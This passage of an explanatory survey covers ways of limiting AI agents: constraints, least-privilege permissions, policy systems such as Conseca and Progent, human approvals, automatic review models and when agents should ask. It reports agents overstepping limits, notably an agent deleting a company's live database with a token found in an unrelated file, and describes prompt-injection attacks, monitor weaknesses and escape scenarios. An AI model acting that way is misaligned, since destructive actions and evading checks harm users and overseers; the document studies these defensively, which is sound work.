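The laboratory assistant is the most convincing of these. Chemistry and persuasion draw on different knowledge, and developers could leave politics and social life out of the training data. The programming agent is the least convincing, because an engineer who can find a security weakness in a program can usually also add one. Mateusz acknowledges the problem and calls a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that cause serious damage. The examples include medical research, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems, so many of the most valuable jobs are high-risk.

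The proposal rests on the conjecture that there is a "Goldilocks Zone", a range of abilities great enough to deliver the main benefits of very advanced AI but too limited to cause a catastrophe. Even if the zone exists, developers still have to reach it. Suppose a drug-research system needs a chemistry score of $c = 7$ on some invented scale and becomes dangerous if its persuasion score $p$ also reaches 5. The zone is then $c \geq 7$ and $p < 5$. If training raises persuasion at half the rate of chemistry, the system reaches $c = 7$ with $p = 3.5$, which is inside the zone. If persuasion rises at 0.8 times the rate, $p$ is 5.6 by then and the system misses the zone.

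The evidence that a system can have some abilities without others is mixed. Mateusz notes that OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level science questions but could not play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that a related model did worse than an older one on some language tasks. Similarly, people with dyslexia have trouble with one skill while their general intelligence is intact. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and an unplanned weakness may disappear in the next version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence that a narrow system can be very useful. However, its developers built it for one kind of problem, so it does not show that a general agent can be made narrow.

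A stranger idea in the post is to train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker system would translate only its answers about medical research into English. If the scientific AI escaped, it would have trouble manipulating anybody online, and a sudden appearance of Sumerian on the internet would be easy to spot. Mateusz does not take the proposal entirely seriously, but it illustrates how designers might withhold an ability from the beginning rather than remove it later.

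The designers of a particular Bounded AI would have to show at least that the forbidden abilities are absent, not just hidden during testing. They would also have to show that these abilities stay absent when somebody connects the model to new tools, because tools can give the whole system abilities that the model alone lacks. They would need to know the domain well enough to recognize harm early and interrupt it, which is why the post rules out automating AI-safety research as a whole. The system would also have to be useful enough that people choose it over an unrestricted competitor.

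No one has demonstrated any of this for a general agent. One commenter doubted that anyone could, with current understanding, build a system that reasons very well in a narrow domain without also reasoning well about the world in general. The proposal is easiest to defend for jobs that a narrow system already does, such as predicting protein shapes.

### Whether enough constraints add up

Some people think the nearest unblocked strategy problem is a weaker argument against constraints than it seems. In the usual debate, one person proposes a goal, another finds a disastrous loophole, the first adds a constraint, and the two continue until the first gives up. But the later loopholes tend to be far more elaborate than the early ones. If taking over the world requires ability $X$ without constraints and a much higher ability $Y$ with them, then the constraints prevent that particular disaster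 for every system between $X$ and $Y$. A constraint only has to make the harmless plan the better option for the system, even if a harmful plan remains possible.

A goal might combine a maximum number of paperclips, a budget of $10,000, a deadline of one year and a rule that the project fails if it causes any death. These limits support one another. With only a quantity limit, a machine might hide for decades to make sure of its result, which the deadline prevents. With only a deadline, it might leave behind something destructive that keeps running, which the rule about deaths covers. That rule would also make it extremely hard to subdue billions of people, since the machine would have to avoid killing even one by accident.

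The argument is stronger than it first appears when the ordinary plan works well. Return to the broom, which has filled the cauldron and is 99.9% sure of it. Suppose some harmful extra step would raise that to 99.99%, but has a probability $s$ of breaking a constraint that reduces the whole score to zero. The step is worth taking only if

$$0.9999\,(1 - s) > 0.999,$$

which means that $s$ must be below about 0.0009. A constraint that catches one violation in a thousand is therefore enough to deter even a maximizer, because it has so little to gain.

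The result changes when the ordinary plan is likely to fail. If it has a 10% chance of success and the harmful plan has a 50% chance, the harmful plan remains better until $s$ exceeds 80%. This agrees with the results of *ScopeBench*, where agents could not finish within their limits and many broke one. Each added constraint can also make matters worse by blocking the ordinary plan. For example, a one-minute deadline that leaves no time for a takeover also leaves no time to plan a product launch.

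Adding constraints also helps less when they share a weakness. Suppose a harmful plan has a 50% chance of getting past any one constraint. If the constraints fail independently, it has about a 3% chance of getting past five and a 0.1% chance of getting past ten. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of some common fault that defeats all of them at once, such as the agent tampering with the program that keeps score. The chance of getting past $n$ constraints becomes

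$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5^n,$$

which is about 8% for five and 5.1% for ten. No number of further constraints brings it below 5%. Constraints that the same people thought of are likely to have the same blind spots, and a very capable system might find a method outside all of them.

The calculation for the broom also assumes that its goal is written as a formula, so that it loses the whole score if it commits a violation. Nobody can guarantee that an instruction in a prompt will affect a language model's choices in the same way.

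The argument is strongest against a takeover, which needs many difficult steps, any of which a constraint can interfere with. Sending the false tip took one form and one click, and the five constraints on Anthropic's list made it no harder. Ten more of the same kind, such as bans on posting reviews or booking tables, would have made no difference. A constraint on something that most harmful plans need is more likely to cover plans nobody foresaw. For example, if the test browser had been able to load pages but not send anything to them, the model could still have written the false tip, but the police would never have received it.

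## Permissions cut to the task

Least privilege is the security rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs. Giving an agent a browser that can load pages but not send anything to them is one application. The rule suits agents because ordinary software outside the model enforces the limits, as with read-only access to a mailbox, so they hold whatever the agent has understood or intends. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) points out that a well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, and that an attacker who has misled a model gains nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action.

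Organizations routinely trust employees with a lot of access. Shajari argues that this works because access controls aren't the only restraint on them. An employee who could empty an account also answers to a supervisor, risks losing their job and professional reputation, and may hold back when something looks wrong even if the rules allow it. An agent has no career to protect and can't be counted on to show the same judgment, so its permissions have to provide more of the restraint.

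### The deleted database

An agent can also pick up access that nobody meant to give it, as happened in the database deletion of April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On April 24, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which is a separate setup for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

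To do so, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account, including deleting the live database. The agent deleted the database with a single request, in nine seconds. The backups appeared to be gone too, and Crane had to restore a three-month-old copy. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars.

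The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. Afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This account is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything, but the extent of the token's permissions is undisputed.

Crane blamed Railway for offering no way to restrict a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the token creation process had not made this option obvious. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented this deletion. But workspace and project tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a token works, not what it can do there. Crane presumably needed to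 manage domains on the live system, so he needed a token that could change domains but not delete anything.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported on April 30 that Railway had recovered the data. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), data now stays recoverable for 48 hours after a program requests its deletion, as it already did after deletions through the company's dashboard. The recovery period doesn't narrow anyone's permissions, but it limits the damage that excessive permissions can cause.

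### A permission for one refund

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026, and their consensus on managing the risks of agents lists least privilege first among ten principles. Under this principle, an agent should have the minimum access for its current task and context, this access should change as the task does, and any increase should need explicit authorization. Traditional permissions, by contrast, often stay the same for as long as a program is in use, so they have to cover every job it might do. The principle also says cloud providers should supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. In the PocketOS case, such an environment could have kept the agent from reading the file with the token.

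Suppose a shop manager tells a customer-service agent to refund this customer up to $50. Written out in full, the permission might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Resource | Order 1182, placed by customer 4417 |
| Operation | Refund to the card that paid for the order |
| Limit on values | $50 in total |
| Expiry | 5 pm today |
| Passing it on | Not allowed |
| Required approval | A supervisor, for any single refund above $30 |

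Let $x$ be the proposed refund, $s$ the amount already refunded and $t$ the time. The payment software first checks that the order, the operation and the agent match the permission. It then allows the refund if

$$s + x \leq 50, \qquad t \leq \text{5 pm}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad x \leq 30 \ \text{ or a supervisor has approved.}$$

The agent proposes three actions during the afternoon:

1. At 2 pm it proposes a refund of $45 for a broken lamp. Everything matches, but the amount is above $30, so the software holds the refund until a supervisor approves it. She does, and $s$ becomes 45.
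2. At 3 pm the customer complains about a scratched vase, and the agent proposes another $10. This is too small to need approval, but $45 + 10 = 55$, so the software refuses. If it had looked at each refund separately, it would have allowed this one and any number of others like it.
3. The agent then proposes a $10 store credit as an apology. The software refuses because the permission covers only refunds to the card. The manager might have been happy to give the credit, but the agent has to ask her.

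The software has to make these checks when the money moves, not when the job begins. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary purchasing agent with a $20,000 spending limit. Partway through several days of negotiation, its principal realizes that he meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the seller may already be acting on the order. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority and recording that number on every approval. If the authority has changed since, the software rejects the old approval and the agent has to apply again.

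A related problem is that permissions often outlast the work they were for, and making them expire solves this. One design in Rashidi's survey gives an agent a separate temporary token for each part of a job and withdraws it as soon as that part is finished.

### Policies written from the request

Few people would fill in a table like this for every errand. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, had a language model do it. Their system, Conseca, works in three steps:

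1. The model reads the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and some trusted background, such as email addresses and folder names. It does not see the contents of emails or files, where a stranger could have planted instructions.
2. It writes a policy that either forbids each operation or states the conditions under which the agent may use it, with a reason in plain English that a person can check.
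3. Ordinary code compares every command from the agent with the policy. If it refuses a command, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

In the paper's example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids all deletion, with the reason "We are not deleting any emails in this task." A similar policy for Emily's request would have protected her promotions. The subject-line rule is probably a mistake, because a reply to an urgent message titled "Server down" would normally keep that title and be blocked.

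Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the system on 20 file and email tasks, using an agent that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared it with having no policy and with two fixed policies. They also planted an email with a request to forward messages about security problems to an employee, an action that was inappropriate for most of the tasks.

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 (average of five trials) | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
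|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each request | 12.0 | Yes |

The agent therefore completed two fewer of the 20 tasks under the tailored policies. In some cases the policies blocked a step that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the simple agent could not find another way. The ban on deletion reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly as much and did not stop the forwarding. This was a small test with invented tasks and a model that is now old, and a better agent might recover from more of the refusals.

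Conseca writes its policy before the agent has read anything, so it has trouble with a request like "do what my manager's email asks", where the permissions needed depend on the contents of the email.

### Policies that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy, which a language model writes from the request, permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes a second policy that also permits reading email, looking up Slack details and posting messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, a third policy restricts posting to that name.

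One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to obey, Progent blocks the attempt because no rule permits sending email. The agent receives an error message and then posts the summary.

The language model that writes the policies could also fall for the planted instruction. Progent therefore compares each new policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of all tool calls that $P$ allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

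$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that it allows nothing new. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if the new policy also removes some permissions. A logic program called an SMT solver makes the comparison, so a persuasive email can't influence the result. In the example, the second policy needs approval and the third does not.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, with a slight drop for some models. A cruder defense that removed whole tools, regardless of how the agent used them, stopped fewer attacks and left more ordinary tasks unfinished.

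The researchers set the approval step to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so it contributed nothing to these figures. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% even without updates. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to check.

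*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text could lead the update step to relax those policies. Shi and colleagues tested the second possibility by planting instructions aimed at the policy writer, again with automatic approval. Attacks succeeded only slightly more often. The first objection stands, and Rashidi likewise found that every enforcement method in the survey assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in writing policies.

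Neither Progent nor Conseca was tested mainly on the kind of overstepping Emily experienced, where the agent does too much without anyone attacking it. Rashidi found the same gap in the survey's access-control papers. The methods should still help, because a rule that forbids deletion works equally well with or without an attacker. But a success rate against attackers does not measure how many unrequested actions a policy would allow. In AgentDojo, for example, Progent left most harmless-looking reading tools open for every task, so the test provides little evidence about agents that read more than they need.

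### Handing work to another agent

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents, and each handover could bypass the first agent's limits. Suppose the manager had let the refund agent pass its permission on, and it asks an accounting agent to refund the customer $200. The accounting agent is allowed to issue refunds of up to $5,000 in its own work. If the payment software checks only the accounting agent's permission, it will issue the $200 refund despite the refund agent's $50 limit.

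The remedy is for authority to shrink or stay the same at each handover:

$$A_{\text{helper}} \subseteq A_{\text{agent}} \subseteq A_{\text{principal}},$$

where each $A$ is the set of actions that the party may take for this job. When the accounting agent works for the refund agent, it may do only what both of their permissions allow, so its limit is the smaller of $50 and $5,000. If the customer really should get $200, the manager can grant a new permission, but the agents can't create one between them.

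Shajari defines a smaller authority as one that is no more permissive in any respect. A permission to refund $30 until midnight is not smaller than one to refund $50 until 5 pm, because it lasts longer. The refund agent therefore may not pass on the $30 permission, even though the amount is lower.

An agent that shares its budget with helpers also has to divide the money among them, because several helpers can each stay within a limit and exceed it together. If the refund agent gives each of five helpers a copy of its $50 permission, they can pay out $250 in total. Their shares have to add up to no more than what is left of the $50. When the manager withdraws the original permission, every helper's share has to end too, which is another reason to check permissions at the moment of payment.

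Common technical standards do not yet address this. Zhu and Cai (2026) conclude in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the main protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other make it easier to exchange work but do not establish that the delegation is trustworthy.

### Where permissions fall short

Whoever writes a permission has to foresee what the task will need. If Emily's agent may read only her inbox, it will miss the promotions her mail program sorts into another folder. She can widen the permission, but after a few failures she may give the agent access to everything. Crane's token has a similar origin, because the easiest token to create was also the most powerful. One study in Rashidi's survey reviewed 290 public reports of misuse and found that agent software often offers only two choices, unrestricted access to files or constant requests for approval.

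A permitted action can also serve an unintended purpose. The refund permission applies whether or not the lamp was really broken. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attacker who persuades an agent to book one legitimate hotel instead of another, because the user asked for a hotel booking. They left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests. Progent also doesn't restrict what the agent tells its user, so an agent without permission to change anything can still give bad advice.

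Permissions work best when software can recognize what the agent is about to do. A request to a payment service specifies the operation, the order and the amount. An agent that operates a computer by mouse may send only the position of a click, and that position could hold a "Refund" button on one page and "Close account" on the next. For this reason, Zhu and Cai consider named operations much easier to check. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot yet handle agents that work through a graphical interface.

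The limits also have to hold in practice, and they did not hold for OpenAI's model in the July test that Schneier and Raghavan describe.

Permissions are hardest to fit to broad tasks. In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues consider what an organization should do when its agent deals with unknown agents on the open internet. One option is to tightly limit the agent's scope. The organization gives it a narrow goal, a few tools and a standard procedure, and makes sure that its agents can't cause serious harm even by combining the actions open to them. This suits jobs such as answering routine customer questions, helping someone choose from a catalogue or turning insurance claims into structured records.

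A locked-down agent has less freedom to act and, in Reid and colleagues' judgment, is far less general-purpose than a typical personal assistant. Their alternative is a broadly capable agent that relies on shared standards to work out which other agents it can trust, but they consider most of the necessary infrastructure immature. A shop can accept the narrower agent because it knows in advance what its customers will ask for. Someone who wants one assistant to answer her mail, book her travel and deal with her bank has to give it access to all three, or grant each permission when it is needed.

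## Asking before acting: approvals, automatic checks and questions

If an agent gets each permission only when it needs it, someone or something has to decide whether to grant it. In the simplest design, the agent pauses before an action and the user clicks to allow or refuse it. A developer can also give that decision to a second AI model, which checks each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as unauthorized by the user. Alternatively, the agent can decide when it is unsure enough to ask the user. Products often mix these designs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, makes the user watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

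### People who approve almost everything

An approval prompt protects a user only if she reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands that an attentive reviewer would also approve, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object in other situations.

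To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic's automatic check, a second model that reviews Claude Code's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed, so combining the two would have stopped 943.

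The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results while announcing that the check would become the default. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show how well either reviewer would catch a mild overstep like the one in Emily's inbox.

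In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomized study from outside Anthropic, participants did better than Anthropic's testers but still approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that appeared in permission prompts, depending on how the system was set up. In the first 94 usable submissions, the system that followed rules participants had written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the one that relied on human review.

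Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). An uninformative prompt might show only the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

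Many users respond by approving fewer actions individually and watching the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone, but nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS in time.

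Some products also treat an approval as permission for similar actions later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approvals as a preference, because they may reflect tiredness or a deadline. The effect of a refusal can also be unclear. One person in the study refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

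Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, not tests on people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sends its reviewer 500 actions a day, including every dangerous one, and she catches 10% of the dangerous ones. If the agent sends only the five most suspicious actions, these might include 60% of the dangerous ones, and she has time to read them properly and catches 80% of those. She then stops $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of the dangerous actions instead of 10%, though this benefit depends on choosing the right five.

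### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's automatic check is one way of choosing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how it works:

1. Some routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review.
2. For the rest, a model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it would block the action, the model considers the same information again and reasons in writing before deciding.
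4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. In the company's tests, including both the explanations and the tool results also made the check worse at catching oversteps. The drawback is that the reviewer may lack the information to trace where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

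Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. The quick judgment alone would have stopped 8.5% of them, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. The company also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The full check missed 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

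In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, is weak evidence that the user consents to overwriting the project's history, because it does not mention doing so. Earlier approval of a similar action is also weak evidence. The model misjudged what the user had authorized, much as agents themselves misjudge the scope of their tasks. Anthropic said the check is better than no review but does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

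By August it had some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This supports the laboratory result, but users chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Another limitation is that a model did the grading. The programmer Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of another claim in the same announcement, that the check had stopped every planted instruction in an outside test.

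### Far more misses on ambiguous requests

An independent test of the check had already appeared in April. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with deliberately unclear limits, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with many similar jobs. An answer key for each request listed the jobs, files or services that the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code attempted 253 changes. Of these, 142 were to something not on the list, and 115 of those went ahead. That miss rate of 81.0% is nearly five times Anthropic's 17%.

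Part of the difference is that the check lets some kinds of action through by design without examining them, and more than a third of the changes were of such a kind. Among the actions it examined, it missed 70.3% of those outside the limits and stopped 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues' cases were also harder, with permitted and forbidden targets placed side by side. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where employees had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Ji and colleagues caution that the two rates are not directly comparable.

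In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found another reason for the high rate. They gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of three programming agents, each with its own automatic check. The checks missed between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't specify whose files they were. A careful human reviewer with the same information might have approved the deletion too.

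Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope and resubmitted the same actions:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Permitted actions stopped, original request | Stopped, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a check stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. Using a stronger reviewing model instead did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 out of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block.

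When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. This is a better result than a check can achieve, since there were no out-of-scope actions to catch. However, the researchers took the scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. Real users leave things out, and the study did not test partial or mistaken statements.

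Some errors remained even with complete statements. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 actions as having little authorization and medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. The check had combined two separate questions: whether the user had permitted an action and how much harm the action would do.

### When a question is worth the interruption

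Since a reviewer cannot enforce a limit it doesn't know about, someone has to supply the missing information, and often only the user can. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, treat asking her as a decision with a cost. The value of a question $q$ is how much better the agent expects to do once it has the answer:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a],$$

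where $y$ runs through the possible answers, $a$ through the available actions, and $U$ is how good the result is for the user. The agent should ask if this value is greater than $c$, the cost of interrupting her. A question is therefore worth more when the request is ambiguous and the stakes are high, and worth nothing if every answer would lead to the same action.

Suppose Emily does tell her agent to delete old promotions, and it finds a batch of shop receipts that might count. It thinks there is a 10% chance that she wants to keep them. Deleting receipts she needs would cost her an hour, leaving unwanted ones would cost her two minutes of tidying, and answering a question would cost her one minute. The expected costs are:

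| Choice | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Delete the receipts | $0.1 \times 60 = 6$ |
| Leave them | $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ |
| Ask, then do as she says | $1$ |

Without asking, the agent's best choice is to leave the receipts, which loses 1.8 minutes. A truthful answer would save that time, so the agent should ask. If Emily is in a meeting and an interruption would take three minutes of her time, the agent should leave the receipts and mention them in its final message. Many questions become unnecessary when the agent has a cautious alternative that loses little time.

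Approval fatigue changes the calculation. If Emily wants to keep the receipts but notices what the prompt says only 13.6% of the time, like the testers in Anthropic's study, asking costs

$$1 + 0.1 \times 0.864 \times 60 \approx 6.2 \text{ minutes.}$$

This is worse than leaving the receipts alone, and slightly worse than deleting them without asking.

Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate what the user might want and how she would answer each possible question. On guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task. But the researchers also gave the model the scores, such as making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal. Emily's agent would have to estimate for itself how much a lost receipt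 matters, and an agent that is wrongly certain of what she wants will calculate that asking has no value.

The calculation also treats permission as something to weigh against time. If the agent thought there was only a 1% chance that Emily wanted the receipts, deleting them would lose 0.6 minutes on average, so it would delete them without asking. That is defensible if she has ordered a deletion and the agent only has to decide what counts as a promotion. But her original request was for suggestions, and a low expected loss doesn't authorize the agent to delete anything.

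Looking for the answer elsewhere is sometimes better than asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person. Each agent can search old records for the missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the information is in the records with probability $p$, and each search finds it with probability $\alpha$ when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

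$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = \alpha = 0.5$, this falls from 25% to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so the agent should eventually stop searching and ask.

The model also supports asking early, because an agent with other work to do can continue while it waits for an answer and so loses little time. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone always puts the questions in the best order, since answering one question delays the answers to all the others. In simulations, their method, which estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. However, they assume that the person always answers correctly, so the model leaves out the main problem with approval prompts.

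Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask may save users much of their effort. Zhang (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited customer-service agents to between one and three questions. This reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, counting both the number of questions and how poor they were. The agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions.

### What agents do when they can ask

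Agents already stop to ask on their own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. These figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

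AuthorizationBench provides some evidence that agents overstep less often in runs where they consult the user. Zhang and colleagues found that agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. An agent that had already noticed a limit may have been more likely both to ask and to respect the limit anyway. The need for permission may also be more obvious in some tasks. After adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of life, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower in runs with a question. The adjustment rules out the explanation that careful models ask more, but not differences between individual tasks or runs. Agents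 may also have asked more often on tasks where they were tempted to overstep, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. An experiment could settle this by randomly making agents ask in some runs and not in others.

The simulated user was also unusually reliable, refusing every out-of-scope action that an agent proposed. A real user who gets tired of prompts and approves most of them would probably prevent fewer oversteps. Even a perfect user can help only if the agent asks about the right thing, which may be why agents still went out of scope in one in seven of the runs where they asked a question.

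### Asking for each instruction or predicting it

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed on Arbital about whether a genie, an AI that carries out instructions, should wait for each instruction or predict it. Their dispute is an extreme version of the choice between a human reviewer and an automatic one. Christiano described a copy of the genie that usually predicts a person's answer instead of asking. He claimed that the copy would fail catastrophically only if the original would too, or if it made an obviously and badly wrong prediction.

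His main argument for the copy was the amount of work that human involvement would require. People overseeing a powerful AI would need other AI systems to help them judge its longer-term decisions, and those systems would need people to oversee them in turn. He thought the total effort could grow exponentially instead of, say, a hundredfold. A safety method that slowed a system this much would leave it at a huge disadvantage against systems that didn't use the method.

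Christiano also thought the necessary predictions were easy, because a system doesn't need a subtle theory of human values to predict that its user will not order her own death. It could also avoid any instruction she had even a 1% chance of strongly objecting to. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink. Christiano's approach treats that order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. According to a comment on Arbital, she would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the AI could learn to avoid such plans without a separate penalty for side effects.

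Yudkowsky mostly accepted that the copy would be safe if its predictions were accurate, but he doubted they would be accurate when it mattered most. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI still predicts "red". That prediction is reasonable given the AI's data, but the person can easily see that it is wrong, which is why Yudkowsky wanted to keep the person involved.

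His other example was a sequence of small errors. Suppose a person has a 3% chance of raising an important objection in each round of instructions. Silence is the most likely response in every single round, so a system that always predicts the most likely response will never predict the objection. Over 100 independent rounds, however, the chance that a real person raises it at least once is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%.$$

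Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice how unlikely a long silence had become. A system could also avoid this error by sampling its predictions according to their probabilities. Neither remedy helps if the system's probabilities are wrong.

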